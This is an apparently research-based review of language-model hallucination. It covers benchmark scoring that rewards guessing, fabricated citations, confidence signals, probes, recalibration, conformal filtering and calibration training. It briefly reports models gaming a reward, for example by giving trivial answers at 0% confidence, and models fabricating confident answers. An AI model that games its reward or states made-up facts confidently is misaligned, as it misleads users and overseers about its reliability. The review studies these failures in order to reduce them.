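Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. In a summary of the paper on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but for every 100 questions it gave only 2 more right answers than the newer model and 49 more wrong ones. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, the newer model would score −4 per 100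 questions and o4-mini −51.

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found no reward for abstaining in four other benchmarks. Two of those are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a random guess earns 0.25 on average.

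The link between these scores and how models behave is less certain. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and they ran no experiment that changed the scoring and retrained a model. Ravikumar cites two findings that support the link. After Yin and colleagues trained models with rewards for correct answers to school mathematics problems, the models more often called software tools that were unavailable, even though the training involved no tools. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, though they compared only two pairs of models. However, developers can evidently resist the incentive, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the SimpleQA questions when the main benchmarks still gave no credit for declining.

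### Stating the penalty in advance

Kalai and colleagues propose adding their threshold rule to the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that each question includes the confidence threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties and told candidates about them.

Stating the threshold matters because the best level of caution depends on the penalty for errors. If the threshold is unstated, a cautious model scores higher when the penalty is large and a bold one when it is small. If it is stated, the best policy is always to answer if and only if the chance of being right exceeds t. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the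 model for a confidence figure. A model that answers the same questions at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 is either not applying the threshold or has no questions on which its confidence falls between the two.

They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if hundreds of others reward guessing. Ravikumar agrees that the main benchmarks must change but thinks that isn't enough, because training and product decisions also affect how often a model declines to answer.

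Stating a penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Ghosh and colleagues found that models sometimes decline to answer even when their stated confidence is high enough that they should. Ordinary users also rarely state a threshold. A doctor who asks for a dose will not specify a 99-point penalty for errors, so the developer or the hospital has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and the user.

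### Why citations are an extreme case

A reference has a fixed form: surnames, a year, a title in academic style, a journal, a volume and page numbers. This form is so common in training data that models rarely get it wrong. The details are arbitrary, like birthdays. No rule determines which volume a paper appeared in, and most papers are mentioned in few documents. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, and a reference has far more plausible wrong versions, so a guess at a whole reference almost never succeeds.

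*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) tested whether models reproduce highly cited papers more accurately. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

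Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training data. For the real papers, he scored how closely the generated reference resembled the true one. This score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. He estimates that memorization starts at about 90 citations and that recall becomes nearly verbatim at about 1,200. The 1,200 figure is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly, so another sample could easily change it. A higher count doesn't guarantee accurate recall either, since GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and pages for a paper with 12,218 citations.

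Models need more repetition to learn some details than others. Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations. Volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for well-known papers. This fits how people write, since a blog post or lecture may name a paper and its first author but seldom gives its page numbers.

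The year had almost no correlation with citation count (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year typical of the topic instead of recalling the actual one. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023. All four wrong references he examines in detail give 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022.

A model can also make errors because a work is famous. GPT-4.1 produced a reference titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with Ian Goodfellow as first author. Goodfellow was the lead author of two famous papers on generative adversarial networks, with nearly identical titles, and other researchers have written surveys of these networks. The model seems to have merged several of these works.

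Requests for references can also push a model towards papers it has rarely seen. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian asked models without search for five references on each of 144 questions. Software could confirm that 38% of Claude Sonnet's references and 24% of GPT-4o's existed. When the prompt also required a range of publication years, always ending in 2025, these shares fell to 12% and 2%. Fewer than 3% of the references were dated outside the required years. The models could easily write a permitted year even though they could not recall enough real papers from that period, some of which probably appeared after their training data ended.

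Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also found more invalid or inconsistent references when prompts had stricter citation requirements. They generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Without citation requirements, the documents more often contained unsupported claims than fabricated references. Dropping the requirement may therefore replace fabricated references with unsupported claims, which are harder to find because there is no reference to look up. Thirty-six documents are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

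A more demanding prompt does not always make a model's references less reliable. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a survey with eight references instead of five, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could confirm rose from 38% to 48%. A survey gives a model more opportunity to cite famous papers. For the small open-weight model Qwen 2.5, the share fell from 9% to 2%, probably because it had fewer real references to draw on.

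### How a familiar name can lead to an invented title

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) partly explains why a model declines one question it cannot answer and invents an answer to another. The researchers broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affect one another.

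By default, a user's question activates a group of features that lead the model to say it cannot answer. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress this default. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognizes the name and answers basketball. It declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features can change the reply.

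This arrangement can fail when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and belongs to his field, but he didn't write it. The model did not recall anything he had written, but his name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, so the model gave a likely title for someone in his field. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

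In the same way, a known author's name could lead a model to state a title that does not exist. The name may appear in thousands of documents, while only a few link it to a particular paper. The name is then very familiar to the model, but the model has learned little about which papers the author wrote. This is a plausible explanation for many fabricated citations, but the study examined selected prompts in one small model from 2024, so it does not establish how often this mechanism causes them or whether current models work the same way.

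### Are these errors inevitable?

The statistical argument allows for language models that avoid such errors. Kalai and colleagues say so themselves and describe a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it answers few questions. A small model can also identify questions it can't answer. In their summary's example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in that language, while one with a little Māori has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

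*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the theory published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, uses "calibrated" in the narrow sense, in which the model's output resembles real text. This is easily confused with the other sense, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the birthday example, a model could avoid all errors by declining every question about a birthday it had never seen. Its δ would be about 0.2, since real text gives those birthdays and the model does not, but its confidence could match its accuracy perfectly, which is what the doctor needs.

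Another impossibility result also allows for abstention. According to Ravikumar, Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system that always answers, and reasons consistently across different wordings of a problem, must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, even in arithmetic. It can avoid this only if it can say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not apply the theorem directly to current language models, because they are not that consistent.

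Search does not remove the need to abstain either. A model can look up a birthday it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Critics also question the bound's assumption that every possible answer to an unseen question is equally likely, which is reasonable for birthdays but often wrong elsewhere. If a drug comes in only three doses, there are two wrong answers, so the term 2/E equals 1 and the bound can never be above zero. A model could also guess the most common dose and often be right. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) similarly object that existing scientific knowledge makes some untested statements more plausible than others. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that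 appeared only once. Models trained on a larger share of these facts made more correct predictions about results that were not in their training data. Stopping a model from saying anything new would therefore prevent some useful guesses, although a guess still needs a warning.

The share of facts seen only once in training also does not predict a particular model's error rate. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to turn the earlier bound into an equation and found that its coefficients varied widely with the model's type, its size and the data. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the claim that its error rate roughly equals the probability of meeting an unseen fact. Both claims depend on an error term being small, but that term grows with the amount of training data unless one makes an extra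 assumption about how probability is spread over facts.

Missing facts may also explain fewer errors in the best models than the birthday example suggests. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

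GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the tested facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them reliably. Most of the failures in this test therefore involved facts the models had stored. The test for recall was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about a fact correctly more than half the time. The facts came from Wikipedia, a common source of training data, so the models have probably stored a smaller share of obscure references.

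These results are consistent with the lower bound, which allows for errors from other causes, but they change the likely remedy. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but often more than 25 percentage points less likely to be recalled. Adding documents would do little for a fact the model has already stored. Letting the model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that it could not recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could also make such facts easier to recall, as long as the model already produced the right answer occasionally.

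## How can confidence be measured and corrected without retraining the model?

A hospital can estimate a finished model's confidence in an answer from token probabilities, the model's own rating of the answer, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's internal activations. These signals usually separate right claims from wrong ones better than chance, but all of them get worse on errors that the model repeats every time. With some labelled answers, the hospital can also correct the confidence figures, or remove doubtful claims until a chosen share of answers contains no errors, though this can remove most of the text.

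| Signal | Procedure | Extra cost per answer | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probability of the tokens in the answer | None | Token probabilities | Overconfident, and affected by wording |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number with the answer | A few tokens | Text only | Numbers too high |
| Self-evaluation | Ask the model whether its answer is true | One short call | Probability of one token | The same gaps in knowledge affect the answer and the check |
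| Agreement | Sample several answers and compare their meanings | Usually 5 to 15 more answers, plus comparisons | Text only | Misses repeated errors |
| Probe | Run a small trained classifier on the activations | Almost none after training | Model weights | Needs many labelled examples |

### Token probabilities

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer letter it chose. Most models were overconfident, but their probabilities still helped to identify wrong answers, with average AUROC ranging from 0.52 for the small Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models had higher AUROC (a correlation of 0.83) but were not better calibrated.

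*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that the probabilities in free text are affected by uncertainty about phrasing as well as uncertainty about the answer. This isn't an issue for multiple-choice answers, because each is a single letter.

Turning on a model's reasoning mode can even reverse the relationship between answer probability and correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A hospital that turns on reasoning would therefore have to test again whether answer probability predicts correctness. It may not have access to token probabilities at all, since Zong and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 mini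 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Stated confidence can be used with any model. Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers to PopQA by stated confidence and kept the top 56%. Of those, 32% were wrong, compared with 53% when the model answered nearly everything. The ranking was useful, but the stated confidence was too high to take literally. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all questions was 0.17 for GPT-5 mini, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.53 for Llama 3 8B. For Llama, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence but slightly worse for identifying wrong answers.

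In self-evaluation, after the model answers, software shows it the answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True", which researchers call P(True). Because the reply has only two forms, this probability does not depend on how many ways there are to phrase an answer such as a dose. However, a model that misremembers a guideline may use the same false memory to check its answer.

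### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of an answer varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to detect confabulations, which they define as arbitrary and incorrect statements. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
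2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. A separate language model usually makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose the model answers the question about the dose ten times. Six answers give 2.5 mg, three give 5 mg and one gives 10 mg. Then

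H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 or 2.30 nats. If the four minority answers had all differed from one another, the entropy would have been 1.23 nats, even though the leading answer still had 60% of the samples. Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so the 2.5 mg and 10 mg answers get the same score. Converting that score into a probability requires labelled data.

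The method requires a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair may need a check in both directions. The same idea can expose an invented reference if the model names different authors each time someone asks who wrote it.

### When every sample repeats the same error

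If all ten answers give the same wrong dose, they form one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten identical right answers. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) reports a case in which a model was asked to divide a third by a half. It repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6, with an entropy of zero, although the right answer is two thirds. Farquhar acknowledged in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) that the method doesn't catch consistent mistakes.

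Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well other signals detect such errors. They took 15 samples per question, on general trivia and school science, from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each signal separately on errors that varied between samples and on errors that every sample repeated. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and question sets.

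| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that every sample repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The last column covers errors on which the samples agree, so semantic entropy fails there almost by definition. The decline of the other signals is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer.

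Larger models do not seem to solve this problem. On the science questions, errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Reasoning can also make errors more alike. In Althoubi's comparison, turning on reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match, and this held for all ten combinations of model size and test. For the smaller model, the probability of a match on one set of mathematics problems rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning still improved accuracy overall, but agreement became weaker evidence that an answer was right.

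Measured confidence also depends on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the choice of tokens. *HACK* (2025) found that more wrong answers looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, so some of the repeated errors they observed might have varied at a higher temperature.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement between samples was barely better than chance at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Measuring how the remaining probability was spread over other tokens worked better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73. Both models are small, but the result concerns high-confidence answers, which readers have the least reason to check.

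### Probes that flag invented names

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. For every token, a linear probe computes

P(invented) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe runs while the model writes, so it can flag a name before the sentence ends.

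In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the names, dates and citations in about 25,000 answers as supported or not. Each item's score was the highest score the probe gave to any of its tokens, because only part of an item may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

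For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A stronger version of the probe reached 0.90, but it adds small trainable weights to the model and can change the model's output unless training limits the change. On medical questions that were not in the training data, the linear probe scored 0.87 and the stronger version 0.91, while semantic entropy fell to 0.60.

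These figures are still low for medical use. When the stronger probe wrongly flagged 10% of the real items, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. If a long answer contains 100 names, dates and references, of which 10 are invented, the probe would catch about 7 of these and also flag 9 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. When the researchers used the probe to make the model abstain on short questions, reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the right answers.

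The probe was trained and tested on labels that contain errors. On passages with inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The probe may therefore be somewhat better or worse than its scores indicate. It also detects invented items, so it can miss a false connection between real ones. For example, if the doctor's trial exists but does not support the dose, the probe may not flag anything.

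A probe can sometimes be used without access to the weights of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one open model could usually detect invented items in another model's text, with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A hospital could try passing a commercial model's answer through an open model with a probe. But the study tested this only among five open models, and the probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones.

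### Which signals work best on long answers

The answer to a doctor's question may contain twenty or more claims, but most of the methods above give the whole answer one score. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most existing methods do not apply directly to individual claims in long text.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to score uncertainty in long texts written by language models. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote biographies and short texts on science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, split each text into claims and graded them against Wikipedia. The researchers then sampled ten more texts for each prompt.

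The simplest method was among the best. It scores each claim by averaging the estimated probabilities that the other texts entail it. The best AUROC for each model and dataset ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, and this method was always within 0.01 of the best. More complex methods, which map how claims and texts support one another, improved very little on it. Five extra texts worked nearly as well as ten.

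Stated confidence ranked below these methods but above one that turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model's answers agree. That method's AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.65, even with its best scoring rule. Some claims don't yield a question with one right answer. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become a question about her profession, but she was also a comedian and a writer, so different answers could all be right.

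Dropping the less certain claims made the texts more accurate. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones. The scores were better at ranking claims than at estimating the probability that each was true, and most methods had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.1.

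These comparisons favour probes when the weights are available and agreement between samples when they are not. No study tests all five signals on long answers from the leading models of late 2026, so the ranking could differ for those answers. Combining signals does not reliably help. Althoubi tried seven ways to weight votes between samples by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and test. None was significantly better than taking the most common answer.

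### Correcting the numbers with labelled answers

Recalibration replaces a model's stated confidence with the accuracy observed in a labelled sample. Suppose a hospital checks 200 claims that a model made with 95% confidence and finds that 160, or 80%, are right. The hospital can then show 80% whenever the model states 95%. To correct other confidence values, it can fit a curve in one of three common ways.

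Temperature scaling works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divides them by a constant T. (This temperature is separate from the sampling setting.) The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 80% are 1.39, so

T = 2.94 ÷ 1.39 = 2.12

The same temperature T turns 99% into 90% and 70% into 60%, and leaves 50% unchanged. When the claims have many different confidence levels, software finds the T that best fits all the labelled claims.

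Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. If claims stated at 60% are right 60% of the time, temperature scaling with T = 2.12 would wrongly lower them to 55%. Platt scaling with a multiplier of 0.39 and an added constant of 0.25 corrects the 95% claims to 80% and leaves the 60% claims unchanged.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It fits a series of steps and averages neighbouring groups that are out of order. If claims stated at 70% are right 65% of the time and an equal number stated at 80% are right 60% of the time, it gives both groups a corrected confidence of 62.5%. It can fit any rising curve but needs more labelled data.

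In the hospital's sample, any of these methods would reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy for the 95% claims from 0.15 to almost zero. However, they would lower the confidence of all 200 claims, 160 right and 40 wrong, from 95% to 80%. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier, leave the order of the claims and therefore the AUROC unchanged, while isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties. The correction is still useful for decisions. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the model would state all 200 claims before the correction and abstain on all of them after it.

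Choosing a rough confidence threshold for declining to answer takes less labelled data than estimating an accurate probability. Plaut and colleagues chose a threshold using only 20 labelled questions, and it substantially improved scores when a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points. But if 16 of 20 claims are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be up to about 18 percentage points higher or lower than 80%. With 200 claims, the margin is about 6 points.

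The correction can also fail when the questions change. Suppose half of the hospital's 95% claims were doses, right 95% of the time, and the other half were citations, right 65% of the time. The corrected figure would be their average, 80%. If doctors begin to ask mainly for citations, that figure will be 15 points too high for most claims. Fitting a separate curve for each kind of claim would help, but a new model version, a new prompt or a switch from typed questions to scans may still require new labels.

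### Removing claims until the answer is probably correct

Conformal filtering uses labelled answers to decide which claims to delete. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it for language models. A hospital that wants 90% of its filtered answers to contain no false claim could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 typical questions and the model's answers, and split each answer into claims.
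2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example from agreement between samples.
3. Have experts label every claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, note the highest score of any false claim. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
5. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90 as the cut-off.
6. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the cut-off and join the rest into readable text.

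The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new question resembles the labelled ones, the highest score of a false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old scores and its own. It falls at or below the cut-off with a probability of at least 90/100, and then no false claim remains. In general, for n labelled answers and an allowed error rate α,

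P(no false claim remains) ≥ 1 − α

When scores do not tie, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% here. The guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, but with a poor score the method deletes more true claims.

Conformal methods assume exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new one can be treated as random draws from the same source. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail if users start phrasing questions differently, or if the model or the software that splits answers into claims changes.

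Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over answers, not a probability for the answer a doctor is reading. The filter could do much better on common drugs than on rare ones. The guarantee also depends on the labellers' judgment of which claims are true, and it counts an empty answer as correct. If the filter empties 50 of 100 answers, all 10 permitted errors could be among the other 50, so one in five of the answers that still contain text could include a false claim.

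Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct GPT-4 answers from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 78% to 93% for short factual questions, while keeping most of the claims. Stricter targets can remove many more claims. Rehman and Yeh (*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions and let the models search repeatedly. They scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages. With a target of 95%, the filter kept 11 to 43% of the claims, and only 17 to 60% of questions had any answer text left.

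Filtering removed the most from GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Before filtering, 65% of its answers were fully supported. Afterwards, only 17% of questions still had an answer, and 89% of those answers were fully supported. The results met the 95% target because empty answers counted as successes.

Some of this loss comes from the small sample. Rehman and Yeh had 60 questions per set and used 30 at a time for calibration, so a 95% target put the cut-off at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the sample. One unusual claim could determine how much text remained. Models from the same family wrote the answers and judged whether the evidence supported them, so the results may not match a human expert's judgment.

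Deletion can also make a true answer misleading. If the filter keeps a recommended dose but removes a warning about kidney function, the advice may be dangerous even though every remaining claim is correct. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also requires the remaining claims to fit together. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites an uncertain claim in less specific terms instead of deleting it. This could replace a wrong year with the correct decade, but a vague dose would be of little use.

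### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

I-CALM, the method that Zong and colleagues propose, changes only the instructions. The prompt asks for a stated confidence, lists five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence", and announces a score: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is better when

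p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7

The researchers compared I-CALM with ranking answers by stated confidence, keeping the same number of answers in both cases. The table gives their results on PopQA.

| Model | Share of questions answered | Wrong with I-CALM | Wrong with ranking by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 52% | 57% |

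With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. The difference between these shares measures how well a model chooses when to abstain, and Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves it by 28.7% on average over the best alternative. That average combines relative gains of 78% for the 2024 model Llama 3 8B and 16% for Gemini with a relative loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. I-CALM still improved the calibration of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, reducing the ECE over all questions from 0.17 to 0.10.

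Each part of the prompt contributed. Without the announced scores, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25% and was worse at choosing when to abstain. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% wrong.

However, the models do not appear to apply the announced scores as a threshold. A calibrated model that answered only above 70% confidence would get at most 30% of its answers wrong, and all three models exceeded that. In another test, apparently without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. This should have raised the threshold from 70% to 99.4%, but the share of wrong answers hardly changed (41.8% and 42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a larger effect, reducing the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. But with that reward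 the model should never have answered, since a right answer earned only 1 point. A hospital that needs a particular threshold would therefore do better to filter the answers by their confidence figures, or to use a model trained to follow a threshold. The tests also covered only short questions with one right answer, so they don't show whether the prompt would help with the doctor's longer question.

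## Can training make a model's confidence match its knowledge?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy, at least on questions like those in the training set. The developer bases the reward on both the model's answer and its stated confidence. In tests on small models, this removed most of the overconfidence and hardly changed accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, a large gap between confidence and accuracy often remains. The usual rewards also barely penalize a model for stating 99% confidence when its true chance of being right is 95%. A developer can also train a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but neither kind of training teaches the model new facts.

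### Why a scoring rule works as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence the model states.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error used in the Brier score. The model gives an answer and then a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

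reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a dose of 2.5 mg has a 60% chance of being right and 5 mg has a 30% chance. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second.

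The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward at q = p would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is much easier to produce an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This made it perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its accuracy was also 0.

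The combined reward also favours discrimination. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a model that states 81% for all of them earns 0.656 per claim. A model that states 95% for the claims with a 95% chance of being right and 60% for those with a 60% chance earns 0.686. If the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two groups, it earns the most by stating 81% for every claim. The "true probability" is the share of right answers among claims the model cannot tell apart.

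A logarithmic rule gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but adding 1 point for a right answer does not always make the likeliest answer the best choice. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Under the logarithmic reward, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, and the expected reward stays negative until that chance reaches about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so it beats an honest attempt below that threshold. Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game that had five options and often gave the model little information. Under the logarithmic reward, the model chose an invalid option with 0% confidence almost every time and got nothing right. Under the squared reward, it got 34% right with an expected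 calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse, though it gave slightly lower accuracy than the squared reward (59.5% against 62.1%).

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. After each answer, the model wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence.

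On the standard HotpotQA test, where both paragraphs are present, the original model answered 40% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.53. Training for correctness alone raised accuracy to 63%, but the model stated a confidence near 100% for almost every answer, so its AUROC was 0.50. Training with the combined reward gave almost the same accuracy and raised AUROC to 0.69. The table compares the two kinds of training on this test and on six others that neither model was trained for.

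| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, combined reward | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63% | 62% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 62% | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
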